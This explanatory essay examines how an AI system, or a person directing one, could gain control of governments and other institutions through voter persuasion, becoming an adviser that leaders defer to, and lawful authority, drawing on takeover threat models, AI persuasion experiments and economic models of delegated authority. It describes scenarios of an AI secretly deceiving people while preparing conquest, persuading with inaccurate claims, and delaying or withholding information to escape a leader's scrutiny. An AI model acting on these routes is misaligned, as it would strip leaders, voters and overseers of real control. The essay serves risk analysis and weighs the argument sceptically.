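# Gaining control of human institutions through persuasion, indispensability and legitimate authority

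## What it means to gain control through existing institutions

Governments, companies and armies control most of the world's money, labour and weapons. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that came to steer these institutions, or a person who steered them with its help, would hold great power without having built up any of these resources. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI count this as one of several ways people in general could lose their say over the future. Others include new weapons, computer intrusion and a sudden lead in technology. Gaining control through institutions involves more familiar activities, such as persuading voters, advising leaders, drafting the options from which leaders choose, becoming too hard to remove and receiving powers by law. People do all of these things every day, so it is hard to tell at what point they would amount to control.

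### The problem of speed

An AI that could do a year's planning in an hour would still have to wait for a factory to be built. Accounts of AI takeover often rely on the AI thinking too fast for anyone to stop it, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes other obstacles to gaining power. Some research needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments. A semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars, and building on this scale takes sites and equipment that outsiders can see. Carlsmith does not treat the step from seeking power to gaining and keeping it as a small one.

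Existing institutions already have some of the equipment and labor an AI system would need. A state has tanks, tax offices and a power grid, and a large company has plants, suppliers and credit. Both also have workers who do as their superiors ask. Carlsmith notes that an AI system would find automated equipment easier to use than equipment that needs human operators, because it would have to pay, persuade, threaten or make promises to those people. An existing institution already gets people to work through its payroll and chain of command.

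When control is gained through existing institutions, the hard part is politics rather than engineering. Politics has its own delays, since parliaments sit on fixed calendars, ministries take years to buy software, and officials stall. Whoever gains control of an army is also limited to the forces it already has, and still faces its existing rivals. Existing hardware usually will not overwhelm every opponent at once, as new hardware might, unless the same actor comes to direct much of it.

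### Early statements of the idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea an influential early form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that he thought would matter to an AI trying to take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and get people to act as it wished. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it far exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In his sample scenario, the AI deceives people while it secretly prepares for a technological conquest, then acts openly, perhaps killing its opponents at the outset.

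Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that such a lead depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The value of controlling an institution also depends on circumstances, so control of one government is worth more when other governments are weak or divided than when they are strong and watchful.

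Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described how AI systems could gain control without a coup. As they make up a growing part of the economy, the incentive to develop more of them and turn control over to them strengthens. He added that gradual and sudden routes can combine, since an AI that had gained much power gradually might later find a way to leap ahead.

Carlsmith's 2021 list is closer to everyday politics. An AI system might lobby, capture regulators, block monitoring, or back particular candidates, companies or dictators. It might also rely mainly on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. In an essay on the risks of AI persuasion the same year, Beth Barnes argued that systems might become very persuasive some years before they could plan over months, because conversations last only minutes or hours and so give a system in training plenty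 of quick feedback. She also found the evidence on existing persuasion techniques mixed, and put the threat at perhaps a tenth of that from the more standard scenarios of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

### Influence, authority and control

These writers use "power", "influence" and "control" loosely, but the differences between them are important. Influence means changing the outcome of some decisions. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, which comes from an office, a law or a contract. Real authority is having the effective say over a decision, whoever holds the formal right.

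The last distinction, between formal and real authority, comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Subordinates can have this kind of control without deceiving anyone. The person with the formal right to decide can always reverse a subordinate, but refrains when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. Aghion and Tirole use a formal model to work out when this happens.

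Control of an institution is stronger. It means being able to settle the institution's important decisions reliably, even when its members would object if they understood. That last condition matters most. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a subordinate loses their say as soon as the boss learns enough to prefer something else, whereas a person or system with control would go on deciding.

Three standard cases illustrate the definitions. In the first, a lobbyist persuades one senator to change her vote. He has had influence, and a great deal of it if the bill passes by a single vote. He would have had none if she had already made up her mind. If she took his advice because she could not judge the clause herself, he also had real authority over that vote. But he is far from controlling the Senate, because he has swayed one senator on one bill, and other lobbyists will compete with him over the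 next.

A chief minister who rules in a king's name may make the appointments and conduct the wars while the king hunts. The king's formal authority is intact, but the minister has real authority over nearly everything. Whether the minister also has control depends on what would happen if the king objected to how he ruled, which may never be tested. If the king could dismiss him and the guards would obey, the minister has authority only as long as the king allows it. But if the guards, the treasury and the provincial governors all answer to the minister, the king's orders against him would have no effect. The two cases look the same from outside until the king and the minister quarrel, so control is hard to measure by watching an institution run smoothly.

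The shogun is a clearer case. For long stretches of Japanese history, a shogun, a military ruler whom the emperor formally appointed, governed the country while the emperor kept the throne. The emperor could understand the arrangement and dislike it, but his dislike alone would not move an army, so the shogun's control did not depend on deceiving him. This kind of control also leaves every office and ceremony in place, so if an AI system had it, the presence of humans in those offices would prove little about who makes the decisions. The comparison with AI is limited because the shogun had a formal commission and his own warriors, while an AI system in his position would need people or machines that obeyed it. The last shogunate fell in 1868, which shows that someone can have control even if others can later take it back.

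*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) considers control from the perspective of whoever might lose it, rather than whoever gains it. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On its account, this requires a capacity to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough resources to cope with obstacles, and parts whose goals fit those of the whole. Control also comes in levels, so a ministry might lose control of how it screens job applicants but keep control of its budget.

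Under their definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. For example, a parliament that can no longer tell which of ten thousand submissions came from voters has lost some control, even if no one else has gained it. Evidence that an institution has become harder to govern therefore does not show that an AI system governs it.

### Two possible beneficiaries

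A misaligned AI might gain control for its own purposes, or a person might gain it by using an obedient AI. Carlsmith's report concerns the misaligned case. He worries that a capable planning system whose goals conflict with ours might seek power without being asked, because power helps with almost any goal.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a paper on who decides in organisations that use AI agents, argues that an agent has no interest of its own in gathering authority. It warns that such an obedient agent is "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its objective, the actions open to it, and the data it uses to work out what it may do. The first claim is too general because, as Carlsmith argues, an agent that doesn't value authority for its own sake might still find it useful for some task. The warning still holds, and it implies that a contractor who configures an agency's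 AI system could have real authority over thousands of the agency's decisions without holding any office there.

Much of the evidence applies to both beneficiaries, because voters and ministers cannot see the motive behind the messages and advice they respond to. Who benefits therefore does not affect whether AI persuasion changes votes, whether officials defer to machine advice, whether drafts and lists of options steer committees, or whether an institution can still manage without a system it has come to rely on. It also makes little difference to how fast authority could pass or how strongly rivals would resist.

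The two cases need different remedies. Research that makes AI systems do what their users intend would address the case where a misaligned system gains control. It would not stop an ambitious person, and may give that person a more dependable tool. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended, in which case a search for hidden goals would find nothing. Under current law, a person can win an election, own shares and sign contracts, while an AI system generally needs a person or a company to do these things for it. But a person grows old and can go to prison, whereas copies of one AI system can work in a hundred offices at once and, as Carlsmith suggests, may coordinate much better than human groups do.

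One case can also contain the other. A president may believe that he directs an obedient system when he is actually in the king's position and the system is in the minister's. He might not find out until he tried to overrule it.

### The argument and its premises

The case for taking this route seriously comes down to four premises:

1. AI systems can gain real authority in important institutions.
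2. Such gains can add up across institutions.
3. This can happen before others respond.
4. Others cannot easily undo it.

If all four premises are true, an AI system, or a person directing one, could come to dominate through existing institutions, with little new hardware. The argument is only that this could happen. It has a similar structure to Carlsmith's argument about misaligned AI, which has six premises, each conditional on those before it. His fifth is that some power-seeking by AI systems would scale up until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. The four premises here describe one way that might happen, and also cover the case of an obedient AI, which he sets aside. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of the kind he describes by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised this to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Those figures cover every route to power, so they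 are not an estimate for this one.

A chain of conditions also tends to seem more likely than it is. If each of the four premises has a 50 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 6 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point without numbers. They describe a path on which consequential authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes, the means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They insist that each step needs its own argument, and that delegation alone does not establish permanent loss.

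**Gaining real authority.** In a weak form this premise is modest, since on Aghion and Tirole's account any well-informed subordinate of a busy boss may have some real authority. It is more doubtful for important decisions, because bosses take more trouble over them. Ministers, for example, often ignore clever advisers. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, disputes that much more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom had compared the relation between a superintelligent machine and a human to that between a human and a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

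Even if Davis is right that AI systems will never gain more than influence, they could still slightly shift a great many votes and purchases. A system with unusual aims, or its owner, might even prefer that to a risky attempt at complete control. The objection also doesn't apply to a country whose ruler already holds formal authority and uses AI systems as staff, and it doesn't address hacking or new weapons.

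Gains in separate institutions add up only if the same actor holds them. If ten ministries each come under the sway of a different AI system with different goals, no one has acquired a decisive strategic advantage, though the people in those ministries may still have lost power. Carlsmith compares their position to that of chimpanzees, who have little say in a world that no single human rules. A common owner, or copies of a single system in all ten ministries, would make the gains much easier to combine.

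*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, suggests that as people earn less, they might pay for fewer independent news outlets, think tanks and universities, leaving them less able to check their governments. This would explain why resistance weakens in several places at once, but it does not show that a single actor gains the power lost in each place.

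If gains in separate institutions do not add up to wider control, the result is isolated cases, such as a captured regulator or a captured company. These are serious and familiar problems, but they fall well short of domination. This limit offers less protection in a centralised state, where the head of government already commands the army, the police and the treasury. An adviser who controls that one office needs little further control elsewhere.

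**Moving before others respond.** To respond, people must both notice a problem and act on it. Carlsmith thinks early failures might well bring recalls, new laws and international agreements, and notes that people have held back from technologies before. Some countries cut their use of nuclear power after nuclear accidents, and societies have declined to clone human beings. But he also notes that climate change was still unsolved when he wrote, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments gave it high-level attention from the late 1960s.

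Others may also fail to respond because they see nothing that needs a response. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described what they call gradual disempowerment. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, incentives within the economy, culture and states pull each of these, in small steps, away from what people want. In this account, each transfer of control suits the parties to it, and nobody both wants to stop the series and is able to. Speed hardly matters, so the premise can be true even if AI systems take decades to gain ground.

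If others do respond in time, the outcome depends as much on the strength of the opposition as on the ability of the system, and the opposition will have AI systems too. The system would then not win easily, but the fight would still do harm.

**Resisting reversal.** How easily people can reverse this kind of control varies widely. A king may quickly dismiss a minister whom nobody else supports, but a government that wants to remove a system from every tax office must first find another way to collect taxes. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when no realistic means of restoring human influence remain. They list decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement among the things that people might retain. Carlsmith adds that people might be able to correct a system but be unwilling to accept the losses involved.

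If others can take the power back, the argument leads only to temporary rule by an AI system or its owner, not to permanent domination. How bad that would be depends on what happens in the meantime. A restored government can cancel a contract or repeal a decree within weeks, but it cannot bring back people killed in a war.

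## Persuading the public and winning elections

Anyone who could reliably change people's votes would have a lawful way to influence a democratic government. Since Barnes wrote about AI persuasion in 2021, researchers have measured it in large experiments. AI systems can now change people's political opinions in a short text conversation, and they do this better than trained humans. It is much less certain that they can swing elections. A campaign must get voters to hold the conversation, and the effect must last until polling day despite the other side's campaigning.

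### AI systems against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people discussed British policy questions by text with either a human or an AI system, without being told which. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. People rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by about 14 points.

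The human persuaders included random members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional charity canvassers. The experts could study the issues beforehand and were offered cash bonuses of £1,000 as an incentive. AI beat the random members of the public by 8.2 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The debaters trailed it by 6.0 points in the first experiment. They then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. After coaching, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

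The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, which made it lose 4.2 points. Without those limits, the AI wrote messages averaging 294 words and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 59 words and took nearly two minutes. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time, rather than from any special insight into the other person. The experiment may also have exaggerated the gap, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting, whereas a real campaigner could paste from a file of prepared answers.

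Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they contain more factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

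This is good evidence for their explanation, but not conclusive. Slowing the AI also made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less, so the number of claims was not the only thing that changed. The researchers also don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little persuasion, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular reader cares about. Readers may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

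If volume is the cause, the effect is limited by how much people will read. Six messages of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words. Most people would need seven or eight minutes to read that, about half the time a typical conversation lasts. If a system wrote ten times as much, people would leave much of it unread.

People give up nothing by changing a rating, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But giving away part of a small windfall is probably much easier than voting against one's party.

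Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A campaign would therefore need to hold its conversations close to the election or repeat them, and it is not yet known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

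The experiments also gave persuaders unusually good conditions. The participants had signed up for paid surveys, whereas voters can delete a campaign's message unread. Each participant heard only one side, with no rival campaign arguing the opposite the next day. All the conversations took place in writing between strangers, so the results may not carry over to speeches, doorstep canvassing or arguments between friends.

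### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Earlier experiments had suggested that the number of claims matters. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported on conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to use one of several persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the other person's moral values. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told a model only to be as persuasive as it could.

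In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although fears about AI persuasion often centre on messages tailored to each voter. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their training after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart.

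The researchers also tried a cheap method in which a second model scores several possible replies and picks the one most likely to persuade. With it, a small model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions. A campaign may therefore not need the largest models, which makes it harder for any one side to keep this ability to itself.

Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single 200-word written message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The first study was much larger and deserves more weight, but given the second, the advantage of conversation is not settled.

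More persuasive systems were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated the models' claims using AI tools, which they checked against professional fact-checkers, and found that 81 per cent were accurate overall. The newer version of GPT-4o was 62 per cent accurate when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other strategies. The researchers estimate that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, but that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

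Models do not seem to persuade people by making false claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that must keep producing claims runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. If he is right, a rule against false claims would only slightly weaken a side with plenty of true facts, but would weaken a side with few much more.

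Voters are unlikely to enforce such a rule themselves. In the 2026 experiments, people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied to them. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. As Hackenburg and colleagues conclude, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy these systems.

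### Votes for candidates

An opinion about a policy is easier to change than a vote for president, since most voters know the main candidates and many support a party. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change voters' minds about candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the journal's press release, 2,306 American citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, and then talked to an AI that argued for one of them. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers had told it to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge the other person's views.

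These conversations had only three rounds of messages. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The AI had more effect when it discussed policies than when it discussed the candidate's personality, and more effect on opponents than on existing supporters. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

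The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the national elections of 2025, with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), compared with almost 4 points for Trump supporters who talked to an AI that favoured Harris. The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

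People can move towards a candidate on a scale without changing their vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 out of 100 in favour of Harris, for example, will probably still vote for Trump. Rand gives a more direct measure in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, reported a different voting intention after the conversation. These are large shifts for a few minutes' chat, but participants stated their intentions immediately after hearing only one side.

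In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told it to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest the models may contain more information that is useful to one side than to the other. If so, a model could treat two campaigns unequally without anyone intending it.

### What campaigns achieve in real elections

Experiments with real campaigns have found much smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In such experiments, a campaign contacts a random selection of voters, for instance by post, by phone or at the door, and researchers compare their choice of candidate with that of voters the campaign did not contact. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average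 effect of contact on candidate choice in American general elections is zero.

Researchers give two reasons why campaigns usually fail to persuade voters close to a general election. Most Americans already vote by party label, and by polling day voters have usually heard the arguments that might sway them. Persuasion works better months ahead, but its effect fades before the election, and the same methods usually stop working as polling day approaches. Campaigns can also persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't settle the choice.

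One more campaign message seems to add almost nothing to what voters have already heard. Kalla and Broockman argue that rival campaigns cancelling out each other's efforts can't explain their result. The rival campaign does not know which voters were randomly chosen for contact, so it cannot reply only to them. If contact worked, those voters would still differ from the rest.

The exceptions include campaigns that run experiments early on to find out which voters respond, and then concentrate on those voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that this method gained one organisation 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. AI could make such experiments cheaper, since campaigns would no longer need people to hold thousands of trial conversations. Campaigns would still need voters who were willing to talk, and the method finds persuadable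 groups only in some elections.

Some of the AI results fit this pattern. The effect was largest on a ballot measure and much smaller in an American presidential race, where party loyalties are strong. The results from Canada and Poland fit less well, because voters there also had party labels. Even the effect of 2 to 3 points among Americans is larger than one would expect from the field experiments for a conversation shortly before an election. AI conversations may overcome some of the resistance that leaflets and canvassers meet, though part of the difference probably comes from asking people right after a conversation they were paid to have.

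The canvassers in the 2026 experiments moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group, although the field experiments suggest that canvassing usually wins no votes in American general elections. The comparison is loose, because the canvassers were British fundraisers discussing policy, not American campaigners discussing candidates. It still suggests that a persuader can do well in an online experiment but win few votes, so AI's larger effect is not a reliable forecast of votes.

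### From conversations to votes

A simple formula shows what a campaign would need in order to turn conversations into votes:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect left on polling day

Suppose that a campaign gets 5 per cent of voters to talk to its AI, and that these conversations raise the share of them who intend to vote for its candidate by three percentage points. If half of this effect lasts until polling day, the candidate's share of the total vote rises by 0.05 × 3 × 0.5, or 0.075 percentage points. Among ten million voters, that is 7,500 votes. If those voters would otherwise have chosen the only rival, the margin shifts by 15,000 votes in the candidate's favour, because the rival also loses 7,500.

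To gain a full point with the same effect per conversation, the campaign would have to reach two-thirds of all voters. Other assumptions give different results:

| Share of voters reached | Effect per conversation (points) | Share left on polling day | Change in vote share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 14% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 3 | 50% | 0.075 |
| 5% | 10 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 30% | 10 | 33% | 1.0 |
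| 67% | 3 | 50% | 1.0 |

The assumption that half the effect persists is high. After a month, about a third of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate remained in Lin and colleagues' study, and 36 to 42 per cent of the effect on policy opinions remained in the 2025 British experiments. The 14 per cent in the first row is the share that remained after five to ten months in the 2026 experiments. The assumed effect of ten points is also high, because it is the upper figure for opposition supporters in Canada and Poland, but the formula applies it to every voter the campaign reaches.

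Holding the conversations in the last week of the campaign would leave less time for the effect to fade, but Kalla and Broockman's evidence suggests that voters are hardest to persuade then.

Small changes can still decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, a margin of about 0.009 percentage points. A change of 0.075 points would have been more than enough to reverse that result. But a persuader can rarely know in advance which election will be that close. An AI that could decide only the closest elections could influence who governs, but when it could do so would depend heavily on luck.

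Reach is the number most likely to change. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to hold long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. A campaign has to find these people and hold their attention, whereas the company behind a popular AI assistant already has users who come to it with questions. If two-thirds of voters used the same assistant and it consistently favoured one candidate, the last row of the table would become more plausible. Journalists and rival campaigns would also be more likely to discover the bias, since they could put the same questions to the assistant and compare its answers. A bias mild enough to escape notice might also have a smaller effect than the open advocacy in the experiments.

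### When both sides use AI

The formula so far does not account for the rival campaign. If both campaigns reach the same share of voters, with equally persuasive systems and equally lasting effects, the two changes cancel. Suppose that each reaches 5 per cent of voters and half of each effect lasts, but one side's AI moves its listeners by four points and the other's by three. The side with the more persuasive AI gains 0.05 × (4 − 3) × 0.5, or 0.025 points. Its gain depends on the gap in persuasiveness between the two systems, however persuasive both are.

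This assumes that each effect stays the same when voters also hear the other side, but it may shrink. Kalla and Broockman cite earlier research in which hearing both sides of a debate limited, and often eliminated, the effect of how an issue was presented. The AI experiments cannot show whether the same would happen to an AI's arguments, because each participant heard from only one persuader.

A lasting lead would require one side to keep better systems, more access to voters or a better case. Better systems may be a hard advantage to keep, given how persuasive a small model became in the 2025 experiments. Money still helps with access to voters, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots groups that could never afford a professional campaign.

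They see a different danger in the companies that supply the systems. Even if two campaigns have equal access to the same model, its developer can influence the contest by choosing which positions the model will argue for. In the previous section's terms, this would be a person using an obedient AI, but a misaligned model might also favour one side for reasons of its own. The campaigns would have some protection because each could test how well the model argued its case and change supplier if the results were poor. Voters who rely on a single assistant have less reason to run such a test.

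Even if the two sides' efforts cancelled out, voters would receive far more political claims than before, a fair number of them false. This could leave voters worse informed without helping either candidate, or better informed if the AI's claims were more accurate than the campaign material they replaced. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

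### What winning an election would give an AI

The paper *Synthetic political actors* describes several people who stood for office with an AI system at the centre of the campaign. In one candidacy, VIC, a human ran for mayor as the AI's legal proxy and won 327 votes. Another, AI Steve, won 179 votes and came last of eight. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that grew out of a campaign known as AI Anno, did much better, winning 11 seats in the House of Representatives in 2026. However, people hold those seats, and they can change their minds about how to use AI.

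If the person directing the AI is the candidate, winning gives them formal authority. But an office has limited powers and usually a fixed term. A president who wants more power than that needs the cooperation of legislators, courts and officials, many of whom owe their positions to someone else. Persuading the public might also help to win a friendly legislature. But if one percentage point of the vote moves from one candidate to the other in each seat, the side that gains wins only the extra seats it would have lost by less than two points. If a twentieth of the seats in a 400-member parliament are that close, 20 seats change hands. This could be enough to bring down a government, but the next one would depend on 20 separate members, each of whom could refuse to support it.

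A persuader who works for somebody else has an even weaker position, because once in office the winner can ignore whoever helped. The persuader's best threat is to support a rival next time. This threat gives the persuader leverage if the winner believes that the AI's help was decisive and that no other supplier could replace it. The small effects in the table make the first belief hard to justify, and the spread of capable models makes the second less plausible. Elections also come only every few years, so the threat is distant for most of a term.

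Referendums may matter more for control than ordinary elections, because they can change the rules themselves. A ruler might ask voters to abolish term limits or give the executive wider powers. Both the field experiments and the AI experiments suggest that persuasion works best on ballot measures. However, the evidence from Massachusetts concerns psychedelic drugs, and a vote on a president's powers would probably divide people by party, which should make them harder to persuade. Even if the ruler won, a human office-holder would hold the new powers. An AI system would have to persuade that person to affect how the powers are used, though the office-holder may come to trust its advice if it is often right.

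## Becoming the adviser that leaders defer to

A leader defers to an adviser when she accepts advice because of who gives it, without checking the reasons. For example, a minister might approve a new tunnel because the adviser who recommends it was right about the last six projects. If she instead read the case for the tunnel and found it convincing, the argument would have persuaded her, and it could have done so whoever sent it.

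Experiments on AI persuasion measured its effects in single conversations between strangers. Deference takes longer to win, but it is more useful to anyone who wants control. An argument usually affects one decision, and a minister can show it to a critic who may find the flaw. Trust in an adviser carries over to later decisions, including those for which the adviser has no good argument. An adviser to a head of government may also need the trust of only one person, whereas a campaign has to reach a large part of the electorate.

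### Officials and their political masters

The German sociologist Max Weber described the weakness of leaders who depend on experts. In his work on bureaucracy, mostly published after his death in 1920, he compared a political master to an amateur facing experts, the trained officials who run the administration. He thought this held whether the master was a monarch, an elected president or a parliament. One of his examples was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees against serfdom came to little because officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

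Beetham (1997), in *Bureaucracy*, quotes Weber's warning that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance", which Weber attributed to bureaucracy's unique capacity to handle complex administration. Officials don't own the offices, equipment or money they work with, so Weber traced their power to their knowledge. That knowledge can be dangerous when officials want something different from what their masters want. The commentary *Max Weber* notes that he attacked the Prussian bureaucracy's claim to be a neutral servant of society and insisted that every bureaucracy has interests of its own. But according to the same commentary, bureaucracy remains, largely in practice as well as in theory, a means by which some other government rules.

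Weber's claim is easy to overstate. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) points out that his model of bureaucracy is an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified picture to compare real cases with, and that it is a mistake to read it as a description or a recommendation. Ministers do sometimes get their way against their officials. Weber himself wanted parliaments to have the power to question officials closely, which would make little sense if amateurs always lost to experts.

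An AI adviser would know more than the minister, as officials often do, but across more subjects. A minister who doubts a tax official can ask the treasury's economists or a retired colleague, whereas one AI system might know tax, defence and water supply better than anyone in the ministry. However, an AI system that only gives advice lacks an official's department, which can carry out the minister's orders or quietly drop them.

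### How an uninformed leader gives up decisions

Aghion and Tirole take Weber's account as their starting point and turn it into a model. A boss and a subordinate face several possible projects, which all look alike until someone investigates. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because by choosing blindly she might pick something worse. If neither of them is informed, they do nothing. So the subordinate has real authority with this probability:

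(1 − E) × e

Suppose a leader has time to master 10 per cent of decisions and her AI adviser masters 95 per cent. Then E is 0.1 and e is 0.95, and the adviser has real authority over 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of decisions. The leader settles 10 per cent herself, and in the remaining 4.5 per cent neither knows enough to act.

The 86 per cent shows who effectively decides, but not whether the leader loses by it. That depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, written α. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both parties prefer the same project, and the leader gains nothing from a project that only the adviser prefers. Leaving aside the cost of her own investigations, her average payoff, as a share of the best possible, is E + (1 − E) × e × α. With the same leader and adviser as before, it varies as follows:

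| Congruence (α) | Adviser decides, and both want the same | Adviser decides, and the leader would have chosen differently | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86% | 0% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 9% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 77% | 19% |

In the first row, real authority has passed to the adviser and the leader has lost nothing by it. In the last row, the adviser mostly serves itself, but the leader still does better by listening, because she would get only 10 per cent without an adviser. A sensible leader may therefore keep deferring to an adviser even when she knows its goals differ from hers.

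This result assumes that the adviser's favourite project never leaves the leader worse off than doing nothing, an assumption that matters a great deal for AI. Aghion and Tirole briefly consider what happens if one of the projects would harm her. She can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows that his proposal is not the harmful one, but this works only if he can give her evidence she can verify. An engineer can show a minister the load tests for a bridge, but an adviser who says that a foreign government is bluffing can rarely offer comparable evidence, so the leader must either trust the judgement or go without it.

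A better adviser also gives the leader less reason to check. In the model, the benefit to her of investigating a little more is proportional to 1 − αe. If α is 0.8, this figure falls from 0.6 when the adviser is informed half the time to 0.24 when the adviser is informed 95 per cent of the time. The leader will therefore investigate less, which lowers E and gives the adviser real authority over still more decisions.

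Leaders defer more to their advisers when they are short of time. A boss with many subordinates knows less about what each is doing. Aghion and Tirole also show that a boss checks a proposal less carefully when the decision is more urgent, and that if she trusts her subordinate enough, she will approve an urgent proposal without checking it at all. They suggest that a subordinate with aims of his own might delay a proposal to leave less time for scrutiny, although the delay might arouse suspicion.

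An adviser may have background knowledge that would make it easier for the leader to investigate projects herself. If she becomes informed, she will choose her own favourite project, which gives the adviser only a fraction β of the benefit it would get from its own favourite. Aghion and Tirole find that the adviser gains from sharing the knowledge only if β is greater than e, the probability that the adviser is informed. An abler adviser therefore needs interests closer to the leader's before it has a reason to share. One that is informed 95 per cent of the time would share only if its interests almost coincided with hers.

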